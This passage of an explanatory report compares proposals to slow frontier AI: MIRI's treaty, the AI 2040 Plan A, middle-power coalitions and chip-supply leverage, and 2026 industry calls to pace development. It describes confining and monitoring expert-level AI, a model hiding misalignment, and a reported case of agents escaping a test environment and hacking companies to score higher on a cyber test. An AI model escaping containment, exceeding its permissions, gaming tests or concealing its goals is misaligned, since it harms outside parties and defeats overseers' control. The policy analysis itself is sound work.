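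MIRI concedes that the threat from AI is less clear than the threat from an invading army and that it doesn't come from outside. Churchill and Stalin did not have to agree on whether Germany was dangerous, but American and Chinese leaders would have to believe in a danger that their own companies are creating and that may never have harmed them. A halt might also have to last for decades, and the danger that justified it would become less visible the more it succeeded. The longest-lived alliance on MIRI's list, between the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, lasted ten years, and an enemy was attacking those allies for most of that time.

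### A slowdown: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents Plan A, a year-by-year story of what its authors think should happen, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. The authors give anything like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if it does happen, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

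As Astral Codex Ten explains, the story assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries behave realistically, which includes cheating when that serves their interests. China agrees to the plan partly because it shares American fears about losing control of AI, and partly because it is behind in the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Some critics consider that benefit to China a reason for Americans to refuse.

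#### The sequence

The main steps, as told by Astral Codex Ten and in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, are these:

1. **Declare compute.** Each country announces what AI computing infrastructure it has. Investigators look for the rest using the sales records of chip companies. The authors estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips.
2. **Pause training.** Developers everywhere stop training new models, probably with devices in data centres that allow existing models to run but prevent training. Customers keep the AI they already have while governments negotiate the permanent rules.
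3. **Move chips to inspected sites.** Both countries put their chips in licensed data centres, which each side's auditors can enter. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.
4. **Resume in the open.** Training starts again in the early 2030s under "total research transparency". Both countries set a ceiling on how capable AI may become and raise it at the same time and by the same amount.
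5. **Pause again.** In the mid-2030s, developers stop at systems about as good as the best human experts in nearly every profession. Huge numbers of these systems work on alignment.
6. **Build superintelligence.** This happens around 2040 if the alignment work has succeeded. If it has not, the pause can continue indefinitely.

Other countries would join as junior partners with little say over the rules. In return for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, a share of the wealth and access to the AI systems.

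The slowdown would be hard to recognise as one, because the economy in the story still grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work, and the government supports everyone else with a dividend from AI. The countries in the story agree to let output no more than double each year, which would allow it to grow about a thousandfold in ten years. The limit is meant to prevent a still faster expansion, in which AI systems improve one another so quickly that people cannot follow what is happening.

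#### Why it takes about a decade

Kokotajlo thinks a few months would be far too little time to solve alignment. A very capable AI system that knows it is misaligned might hide this until nobody could stop it, so developers cannot simply run tests and fix what they find. They will probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and repeat some training runs with a different design. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment even in ten years. But a billion AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might do it within a few years if they were honest and cooperative.

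At first, nobody would know whether the expert-level AI systems could be trusted, so Plan A begins by confining them to data centres with connections so slow that copying a system out would take decades. Other AI systems, built by different companies and countries, would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers would also create misaligned systems on purpose, under strict control, to study how they behave. Once researchers had learned to make honest expert-level AI, they would give it more of the work. The goal is a system whose good behaviour they can prove, or at least understand much better than they understand today's models.

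Such confinement would not hold a superintelligence, so the plan stops at the level of human experts. It does not call for waiting there much longer than necessary, because agreements weaken over time. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. A longer wait would also give secret projects more time to succeed, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous systems on equipment too small to find.

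#### Why each country regulates its own companies

Under Plan A, American officials would regulate American companies and Chinese officials would regulate Chinese ones, with no world regulator. Total research transparency makes this possible. Companies would publish their algorithms, their training code and records of what happens in the data centres where they train models. The finished models and customers' conversations with them would stay secret.

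*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that public AI research would help governments agree on safety rules. A good rule may depend on fine details of how a company trains its models. If those details were secret, a global regulator would have two bad choices. It could send in experts sworn to secrecy, and the world would have to trust that small group. Or it could impose crude rules that don't require the details, such as a limit on compute. If the research is public, the United States and China can each see how the other's companies work and what rules they follow, and can negotiate until the rules match.

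For example, many current models write out their reasoning in words, which lets people check it for signs of bad intentions. Suppose a company finds that a model works better if it reasons in a form that nobody can read. In a race, its competitors would have to copy the method. Under Plan A, both governments could see and ban it, then let companies use more chips to make up for the lost performance. Safety researchers use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up by choosing a safer method, and a slowdown makes it possible to accept a much larger one. *Five counterintuitive insights* says this matters more than the length of the slowdown.

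Openness is also meant to give companies less reason to hurry, since competitors could copy every discovery. Newcomers in other countries could catch up, so no single company or government would end up controlling the best AI. The public could also see what values a company was training into its models. But companies would lose valuable secrets, and they would have little reason to pay for safety research that benefits everyone equally, so the plan has governments subsidise that research.

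A more serious drawback is that a secret project could use the published research too. *Five counterintuitive insights* gives rough estimates for three levels of openness:

| Approach | Share of progress a secret project could use | Share of safety information that reaches the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Publish code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Auditors see them and publish agreed findings | 24% | 40% |
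| Auditors see them and reveal almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

The figures are one author's guesses, but the choice is real. The author accepts the larger leak because governments and outside scientists would otherwise have little information to judge whether a system was safe.

#### What happens to the chips if the deal collapses

Because published algorithms spread everywhere, the plan aims to slow algorithmic progress and let AI improve mainly through additional chips, which inspectors can count and guard. More chips also help cover the safety tax. But if the deal broke down after several years, both countries would resume racing with far more compute than before. *Five counterintuitive insights* concedes that this could be more dangerous than never having slowed down, and other critics have taken the objection further.

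Under the proposed remedy, each country would build its new data centres next to its rival. American ones would go in Mongolia, which borders China, and Chinese ones in Canada. Neither country could defend its centres there. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own machines as it left, so that the other could not capture them. Both would then have only their smaller stocks of chips at home, whose relative sizes would reflect the balance of power before the deal. Alternatively, each side could have a switch that disables the other's new chips.

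Under this arrangement, neither country would gain computing power by breaking the agreement. But Mongolia and Canada would have to agree to host a great deal of valuable equipment that foreign governments planned to blow up in a crisis. The arrangement would also work only for hardware. Nobody could withdraw ten years of published research, so a renewed race would start with much better algorithms than the old one.

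### How the two designs differ

| | MIRI's halt | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **What it restricts** | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, research that makes general AI stronger or cheaper, and large groups of chips outside inspected sites | AI capability above a ceiling that rises in steps, secret research, and chips outside inspected sites |
| **For how long** | Until alignment has a strong record of success, possibly decades | About ten years, or longer if alignment remains unsolved |
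| **What alignment research may continue** | Work on existing models and on new models within the limits, plus safety tests with an exemption | Work on increasingly capable models, much of it by expert-level AI |
| **What each state gives up** | More capable general AI, any lead, and the privacy of its data centres and AI researchers | Its companies' research secrets, any lead, and safe locations for its new data centres |
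| **What would make it fail, according to its authors** | Too little political will, an outsider or secret state project, or new methods that need far fewer chips | Collapse of the deal, or a secret project that overtakes the public ones |

The designs are similar, and Kokotajlo commented on an early version of MIRI's paper. In both, the United States and China have enough power to bring in most other countries, and chips are the easiest thing to control. Neither design requires the two governments to trust each other, but the checks might not work well enough.

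The deepest disagreement is over expert-level AI. Plan A needs it to solve alignment, while MIRI wants to stop before anyone builds it. Scher and colleagues doubt that the first expert-level systems could solve such difficult problems quickly. More capable systems might, but building them would add to the danger, and any of these systems could be misaligned or impossible to control. Scher and colleagues therefore call relying on AI for this work "an irresponsible gamble". *Five counterintuitive insights* replies that a halt could leave researchers studying the wrong thing. Years of work on AI systems that predate the transformer might have been mostly useless for today's models.

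MIRI's rules could also unintentionally hinder alignment research. Researchers may well need new training methods to make AI safer. Under the treaty, they could not try a new method in a run larger than 10²² operations until officials added it to the approved list. Officials might hesitate to add it, since many methods that make a model more obedient or honest also make it more useful.

The two groups also differ on how long an agreement can last. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that a slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously decaying in its first ten years. If those odds stayed the same each decade, an agreement would have a one in eight chance of lasting thirty years. The paper gives this as its main reason for preferring Plan A to a complete shutdown. The estimate is a judgement about an untried deal, and a halt might be more or less durable. Still, anyone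 who wants a halt of several decades needs a reason to expect much better odds.

But a collapse at the wrong moment would be worse under Plan A than under MIRI's halt. If the deal failed in 2037, during the long pause, several companies in different countries would already have AI as good as the best human scientists, and they could start using it to build something better the next day. If MIRI's halt had started in 2025 and failed after the same number of years, the race would have resumed from roughly the models of 2025. The halt's advantage shrinks the longer governments wait to start it. Scher and colleagues assumed in writing the treaty that existing models could not do much to advance AI research by themselves, but Kokotajlo now expects AI to fully automate that research by about the end of 2028. A halt that began after that would have to control how people used existing models as well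 as the training of new ones, which Scher and colleagues say would be far more intrusive.

Secret projects threaten both a halt and Plan A. In a halt, the legal AI programmes stand still, so a secret project can overtake them even if it moves slowly. Under Plan A, the legal programmes keep advancing for several years, and a secret project with a small share of the world's chips would struggle to keep up, though it could copy everything they published. The AI Futures Project gives a secret project less than a 10% chance of victory in its main story. *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the risk at about 20%, including cases where such a project forces the others to abandon the deal. Team members disagreed about this risk while writing, and *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that they remain substantially uncertain.

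The MIRI treaty is clearer than Plan A about who decides. It gives the two countries a council, vetoes and deadlines, while Plan A has no real decision procedures, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* But Plan A offers governments far more for signing. They would get rapid growth and cures for diseases within a few years, while MIRI asks them to do without more powerful general AI for as long as alignment takes to solve.

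Some commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan would combine the designs differently. One proposed severely limiting the supply of chips while letting research on algorithms continue as fast as those limits allowed, and thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. Another wanted to stop researchers from sharing new algorithms at all, arguing that someone would otherwise publish a method efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. One of the plan's authors replied that such a ban would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was, but was open to stricter versions and said that a complete shutdown "might even be better than Plan A".

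Kokotajlo also now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. The United States could start without waiting for a treaty because Chinese progress still depends heavily on American advances. But if Chinese companies learned to advance without American help, the United States would have to secure an agreement with China before those companies caught up.

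## The case for a coalition of middle powers

Neither MIRI's treaty nor Plan A can start until the United States and China agree. Other proposals start with middle powers and try to make the superpowers follow. Middle powers are states with economic or diplomatic weight but no leading AI programme. Political scientists disagree about which states qualify, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out. Typical examples in debates about AI are the United Kingdom, France, Japan and Canada.

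Some versions of the idea rely on persuasion. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, argues that AI safety now depends on "a reluctant coalition" of middle powers, because the United States and China both put their technological advantage first. Capri wants the coalition to build shared institutions, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, and to work directly with American AI companies. The two proposals described below would instead have middle powers threaten the superpowers.

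### The Vassal's Wager

A weaker state usually protects itself by siding with a stronger one. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) calls the AI version of this strategy the "Vassal's Wager". A middle power allies itself with one superpower, hopes that its patron wins the race to superintelligence, and hopes to keep its sovereignty afterwards.

An ally that backs its patron in the AI race is betting on four things. The patron must win the race, keep control of what it builds, avoid a war with a rival that sees defeat coming, and then respect its ally's independence although nothing forces it to. If the patron has an even chance of winning, and each of the other conditions has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have, the bet succeeds about one time in four. These numbers are only an illustration, but the ally has little influence over any of the four conditions, and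 it has no recourse if the patron wins and then breaks its promises.

Allying with a superpower still has advantages. In a February 2026 research paper, Chatham House, a London think tank, noted that an ally gets the most advanced technology quickly and without paying to develop it. Such an alliance can be the most rational choice for a state facing acute security threats. But junior partners can do little if the superpower's priorities change.

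American allies lost access to Anthropic's most advanced model, Mythos, in June 2026. Less than two weeks after the company extended access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, the model's more limited public version (Winter-Levy et al., *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions.

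Staying neutral does not protect a middle power from these dangers, because a war between superpowers or an uncontrolled AI system would harm it anyway. The Vassal's Wager is therefore a mistake only if middle powers have a better option. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* finds that no middle power could reliably stop the race alone, so the remaining option is to act together.

### An agreement to make the superpowers join

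"How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence" is a follow-up paper from the same team at the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI. It leaves the rules on training and inspections to other proposals, such as the verification articles of MIRI's treaty. Its own agreement gives a group of countries four tools for pushing everyone else to accept such rules.

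Trade restrictions are meant to give superpowers a reason to join. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. A superpower outside the coalition would lose suppliers and customers, and would get both back by joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention works partly this way, since its members may not sell certain chemicals to countries that have not joined.

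As a country's AI research outside the agreed rules became more dangerous, coalition members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes, and finally to complete economic isolation. A government deciding whether to let AI systems take over more of its AI research would know that this step would bring heavier penalties than the last one.

Some governments might accept any economic loss for a chance at permanent dominance. To deter them from a final push to superintelligence, the agreement gives members a right of pre-emptive self-defence. Members would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so in the coalition's view a member could lawfully use force to stop it. But the UN Charter allows self-defence when an armed attack occurs, and a superpower would certainly deny that training a model is one.

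The last tool is joint escalation. The agreement would set red lines in advance and tie a specific response to each, so that all members act together. If one country imposed sanctions alone, a superpower could punish it to deter others, but punishing dozens of countries at once would be much harder.

None of this would begin until the signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and at least 20% of its population. The delay keeps early members from making large sacrifices, or provoking a superpower, while the coalition is too weak to achieve anything. The economic condition is fairly easy to meet. At market exchange rates, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan together produce about a quarter of the world's output. But they have less than a tenth of its people, so the coalition would also need India or several other very populous countries. Neither condition requires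 a member that makes advanced chips or chipmaking machines, so the coalition could have little power over the AI industry when the agreement comes into force.

The hope is that the coalition's growth would then reinforce itself. Each new member would make staying outside more harmful, until one superpower could badly damage its rival by joining and leaving it to face the rest of the world alone. The proposal depends on starting early. Economic and diplomatic pressure might be enough while superintelligence seems distant, but a government that believes it is close to victory may endure even total isolation for a few years.

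One reader of the proposal argued that American or Chinese leaders who thought superintelligence was two to five years away would accept enormous economic costs. One author agreed and expected that the coalition would have to use at least some of its penalties, but thought severe economic measures could still slow the superpowers' AI programmes and give members time to prepare a military deterrent. This means that if the coalition starts late, its success depends on the threat of war.

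### A European coalition with its own deterrent

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), proposed in 2026, builds on that threat from the start. France, the United Kingdom and other willing European states would begin a coalition that any country could join. It could start with Europe's largest economies, or with only Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and then admit countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea. The aim is to bring in the United States and China as well.

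#### What members would build

The coalition would eventually create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would gather most of the world's frontier AI chips in a few guarded sites. The organization would develop AI there under close monitoring and share the results. It could pause the work if researchers could not make the systems safe. Quotas for computing power would reflect each country's population and needs. The plan is modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, in which recent enemies put two industries essential for war under a common authority.

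An organisation with so much computing power would itself be dangerous, so its members would have two ways to stop it. A large minority, perhaps 30% (six countries in a coalition of 20), could switch off its chips remotely. In an extreme case, a single country could bomb the data centres, which would be in remote areas to limit casualties. The proposal calls this arrangement "multi-sovereign" because many governments would each keep some power to halt dangerous AI. It extends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt.

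#### How members would treat holdouts

European governments would first try to persuade other countries that pursuing AI beyond certain thresholds outside a common framework threatens everyone. They would then announce in advance what might make them intervene. This could include using AI to do a substantial share of AI research outside that framework, or being too secretive about computing power. If a country carried on, Europe would begin with market restrictions and then move to cyberattacks and other sabotage, with missile strikes on the country's AI data centres as a last resort.

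The thresholds would be deliberately vague, so that governments could choose a response that suits the situation and would not be forced to attack to keep their word. The Conjecture and ControlAI agreement instead defines red lines and sets a fixed response to each. Vagueness may suit France, whose president can decide alone. A coalition has more reason to prefer defined red lines, because its members would otherwise have to agree during a crisis on whether a superpower had crossed one, and the superpower would have an incentive to prolong their disagreement.

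To support these threats, France and the United Kingdom would make their nuclear forces harder to destroy, for example by putting French missiles on mobile launchers in willing neighbouring countries. MSADS argues that the United States would not answer a strike on its data centres with nuclear weapons, because France could destroy roughly half of the American economy in return. It also points out that Ukraine has hit targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so this is weak evidence of how Washington would react to missiles from an ally. The United States could also retaliate in many ways without using nuclear weapons.

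The timetable is another weakness. France proposed the Coal and Steel Community in May 1950, and its institutions began work about 27 months later. At that speed, an organisation proposed in December 2026 would open in early 2029, just after the date by which Kokotajlo expects AI to have fully automated AI research. According to MSADS, France is unlikely to start applying pressure until AI is already doing a substantial share of AI research. There might still be time to protect Europe's independence, because MSADS expects the United States to need more than three to five years after AGI to gain a decisive military advantage. But humans could lose control of AI well before then.

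If broad cooperation does not come in time, MSADS recommends something close to Aschenbrenner's alliance of democracies as the second-best option, with a pause when AI could automate AI research. MSADS expresses uncertainty about whether the strategy as a whole would do more good than harm.

### Testing the idea on chips

Both proposals need a way to hurt a superpower without war, and the most promising is to use the supply chain for AI chips. American companies design the leading chips, but Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML to print circuits onto silicon. South Korean companies provide much of the memory, and Japan is a major source of materials and equipment. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) observe that ASML's position gives Europe "great leverage" in the contest over chips.

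Suppose these countries wanted to stop the United States from starting a much larger training run. If the Netherlands halted exports of lithography machines, existing factories would go on making chips, and American AI companies would be affected mainly when they needed more chips than those factories could produce. If Taiwan stopped shipping finished chips, new American data centres would run short much sooner. South Korea could have a similar effect by withholding memory chips. Taiwan and South Korea could therefore act fastest, but they are also two of the countries that rely most on American military protection.

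Using this leverage would also cost the suppliers heavily. Chips are among the main exports of both Taiwan and South Korea, and ASML would lose some of its best customers. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, a critic of the Conjecture and ControlAI paper, calls using it "economically suicidal". Every country would benefit from a slower race, but a few suppliers would bear most of the cost, so a coalition that wanted them to act would have to compensate them on a very large scale.

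A government also needs legal power over the companies concerned. Hosting either their headquarters or their production does not by itself give it control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between the two. Swiss companies hold nine of the AI supply chain positions recorded in the report, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam.

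#### How Washington could answer

Brookings expects that even a mild effort by middle powers to depend less on American technology could provoke retaliation. The United States could attach conditions to exports of advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, or use security ties to discourage countries from taking part. It could also invoke Section 232, a trade law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. The United States already claims authority, under its foreign direct product rules, over some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. Such rules can cover ASML's most advanced machines, partly because their light source comes from California.

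The Netherlands faced this kind of pressure in November 2026. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan tighten their controls on sales to China or face American restrictions on their chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passed, the government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times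 that cites Reuters.

The dispute shows that European governments will act together to defend an important company, but the Dutch were defending ASML's right to sell to China. An agreement to prevent superintelligence would require them to give up sales to a far more important partner. *Challenges to Chokepoints* notes that nobody has tested empirically how far middle powers can use such positions to change a leading power's decisions.

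A smaller case suggests that the effect may not last. In 2019, during a dispute over reparations for colonial rule, Japan restricted its exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make screens and memory chips. Japan made 70% to 90% of the world's supply, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The Tech Cold War* (2026). South Korea found other suppliers and supported its own producers, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. ASML and TSMC would be much harder to replace, but superpowers could build domestic supply chains "in a handful of years", according to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*.

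A delay of a few years could still be worthwhile, since some supporters of a slowdown want roughly that long. But a superpower would start building its own supply chain as soon as it took the threat seriously, so middle powers can't count on the threat working twice. They have already used much of this leverage against China, because export controls keep ASML's most advanced machines out of the country. They could offer to restore sales if China joined, but Washington would probably resist that more than anything else.

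Middle powers could instead use their supply-chain leverage to keep access to American AI. Winter-Levy and colleagues think this leverage would be most valuable if progress is fast and the best American models are far ahead of cheap alternatives. In that case, they suggest using it to keep access to those models, much as Forethought does. A government can hardly demand the newest American AI while threatening to cut off chips unless the Americans stop building it. Brookings advises against using supply-chain positions to apply pressure at all, because this would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

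### Pressure on individual members

A coalition that could hurt a superpower would still have to stay together. The reader who raised the problem of timing also objected that the United States would not retaliate against all members equally. It could make each member a private offer, and the first to leave might get the best terms. China has its own ways of doing the same. Leicht similarly criticizes the agreement as an all-in strategy with no off-ramps and "great rewards for defection".

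Suppose a coalition of 20 countries is slowing American AI with an embargo, and Washington offers one of them guaranteed chips and lower tariffs if it leaves. If the other 19 keep the embargo going, that country gets the chips and still benefits from the slower race. If the coalition is about to collapse, it has even more reason to leave early. Every member can reason this way and knows that the others can too.

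The author who replied admitted that the first version of the proposal had not dealt with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. These might keep an existing coalition together, but they would make governments more hesitant to sign. The remaining members would also have to impose the penalties, which would do them some harm too, while a superpower was already punishing them.

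The argument relied more on conviction. A country would be hard to bribe if its leaders believed that superintelligence would end in human extinction or, at best, in an American victory that effectively dissolved their state. This is a reasonable answer for governments that hold those beliefs. But the coalition needs a fifth of the world's population, and probably several chip suppliers, so it cannot be limited to the most convinced governments.

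Washington already has a framework it could use for this purpose. Japan, South Korea and the EU all belong to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, which had 24 signatories by September 2026. The EU joined in late June, the same month the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models. According to Brookings, a draft State Department letter reported by Reuters in August says that countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter, and its immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording would also cover a coalition of middle powers.

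### Weapons instead of a coalition

A threatened state might rely on itself. Another reader argued that middle powers would feel strong pressure to acquire weapons of mass destruction, perhaps with systems that retaliate automatically if someone attacks. Such weapons are probably much cheaper than a national AI industry, and a government would not need to coordinate with anyone. Leaders would be most tempted if they feared the loss of sovereignty more than extinction. Joining a coalition also means giving up some sovereignty, particularly if members promise to fight.

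A nuclear threat can protect a country against invasion, but it is a poor way to stop AI research. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a paper from Conjecture and ControlAI, argues that a superpower might reasonably doubt that anyone would carry out such a threat, because nobody can say exactly which experiment crosses the red line and the only response is catastrophic. Nuclear weapons would also do nothing to make an uncontrolled AI system safer. A coalition, by contrast, can start with small penalties and increase them.

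MSADS relies on both weapons and a coalition, with British and French nuclear forces protecting the coalition while it grows. But a country without nuclear weapons might not trust Britain or France to risk destruction on its behalf. If that country built its own, the coalition would have set off a nuclear arms race in its attempt to stop the AI race.

### Whether middle powers should try at all

Leicht thinks middle powers should give up trying to control American and Chinese AI development. In Leicht's view, the US government will never let other countries decide what its companies may build, and campaigns for such control make Americans more hostile to AI safety. Middle powers also have urgent problems at home. Criminals and terrorists with access to AI may find these countries easier targets, and if American companies replace workers there, local governments cannot tax the profits as the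 United States can. Leicht wants safety advocates to help with these problems and with the national AI strategies that many governments now need.

This advice could make middle powers safer whatever the superpowers do, but it does not slow the race. Waiting could also make the race harder to influence later. A middle power loses bargaining power if foreign companies automate large parts of its economy, and the United States and China may come to depend less on its factories. Leicht sees one way for middle powers to regain influence over AI development, which is to become much stronger first by pursuing their own interests. Leicht also acknowledges that if the next few years go badly enough for countries with important positions in the chip supply chain, they might use those positions to try to halt AI development, however much this harmed them.

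## Whether rivalry between states sets the pace

Every coalition described so far would work by pressuring or reassuring governments, but private companies build the leading AI systems. What a coalition can achieve therefore depends on how much of the companies' haste comes from rivalry between states rather than competition with each other.

### What Washington means by winning

American officials talk as if they were racing China. A congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project-style AI programme in 2024, and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan begins by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. In September 2026, President Trump answered company leaders' calls for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

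US officials have meant different things by winning the AI race. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration came to fear that the first country with AGI would dominate permanently, and it restricted China's access to advanced chips partly for that reason. Trump's advisers disagreed about whether AGI was close. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which would make the race a contest for customers. Rendall and colleagues think the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing, because it has repeatedly loosened chip export controls.

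A government determined to build superintelligence first would have to give up that goal to join a coalition that caps AI capability, but a government that mainly wants the world to buy American AI could accept a common cap as long as its companies could keep selling products below it.

Officials have also used China as a reason not to regulate. On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and Sacks said R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 can hardly have caused the decision, so in this case Sacks was using China to defend a choice Trump had already made.

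### How companies use China as an argument

In *When the chips are down* (April 2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu and colleagues study how technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China. A co-author presents much of their evidence in the Transformer article. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that keeping up would take billions of dollars of public money. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would cause the United States to fall behind Chinese competitors.

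The argument became a common objection to safety rules. In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill requiring developers to test powerful models before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later, OpenAI's recommendations for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to build data centres faster and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Anthropic and Google making similar appeals to Chinese or global competition. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the idea of an arms race wins American AI companies support from their own government, and potentially from others.

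Companies have used competition with China to argue for opposing policies. Anthropic has cited China in favour of tighter export controls on chips, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A company can profit from a true argument, though, so this record does not show that Chinese competition is imaginary.

According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the actual race to AGI is between companies mostly headquartered in the United States. The sums involved support this view. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and Axios reports that about 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI. Investors who have put in that much money would press for growth even if China had no AI industry.

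### What China is aiming for

China's government wants to lead in AI. Its 2017 national plan set the goal of becoming a world leader by 2030, and American fears of losing a race date from that plan. But leading in AI need not mean building superintelligence first. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls China's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI through industry to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

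China's actions also do not look like a crash programme. According to Transformer, the government has made no concerted attempt to take central control of the country's compute, which a large state-led AGI project would need. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have said they want to build AGI, but their companies have much less money than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

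Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology in AI development than in the nuclear arms race, and find no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of such a contest is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Some evidence points the other way. *The three main doctrines* cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Both show that Beijing regards AI as strategically important, but a government that wanted AI mainly for its factories might do the same. Rendall and colleagues also limit their claim to what China says and does in public, which would not reveal a secret programme.

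Even if China cares more about applying AI than about racing to build more powerful systems, its companies are close enough behind to catch up with American ones that stopped, so American fears of pausing alone are reasonable. But if China does have those priorities, a joint agreement should be easier to reach. Beijing would lose little by promising not to build systems it is not pursuing, provided the rules left room for AI in factories and hospitals.

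That opportunity may not last. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could push China into one. When the AI Action Plan came out, Chinese and foreign experts were meeting at a conference in Shanghai. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

### How the companies came to ask for a slowdown

In 2026, several of the companies that had warned about China began asking for help slowing down. On 3 June, OpenAI argued in a report that democratic governments should have the final say over the rules for AI, and that no single company should decide the pace of AI development. The next day, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

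Anthropic was worried that AI might soon design its own successors. Semafor reported that the company's model, Claude, was already writing about 80% of its code and proposing directions for research. Anthropic suggested treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a pause. All the leading developers would have to take part, and each would need a credible way to show that it had slowed down.

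On 8 June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further than their company's earlier report by proposing an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when safety and alignment work needed time to keep up. They expected AI to be doing a significant share of OpenAI's research by March 2028, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

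Two developments that summer made the issue more urgent. First, the US government showed that it could hold back its own companies. It issued the order that led Anthropic to suspend two models, and Nolan reported that it also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These orders restricted who could use finished models but did not limit the development of new ones. Second, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training.

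A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that competition discourages each company and each country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technology and rules that would make it possible "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

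According to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on GitHub as *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,134 people had signed by that evening, 267 of them anonymously. The total reached 1,224 the next day. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a rough count by company, which uses LinkedIn for the number of employees:

| Company | Signatories | Share of employees |
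|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

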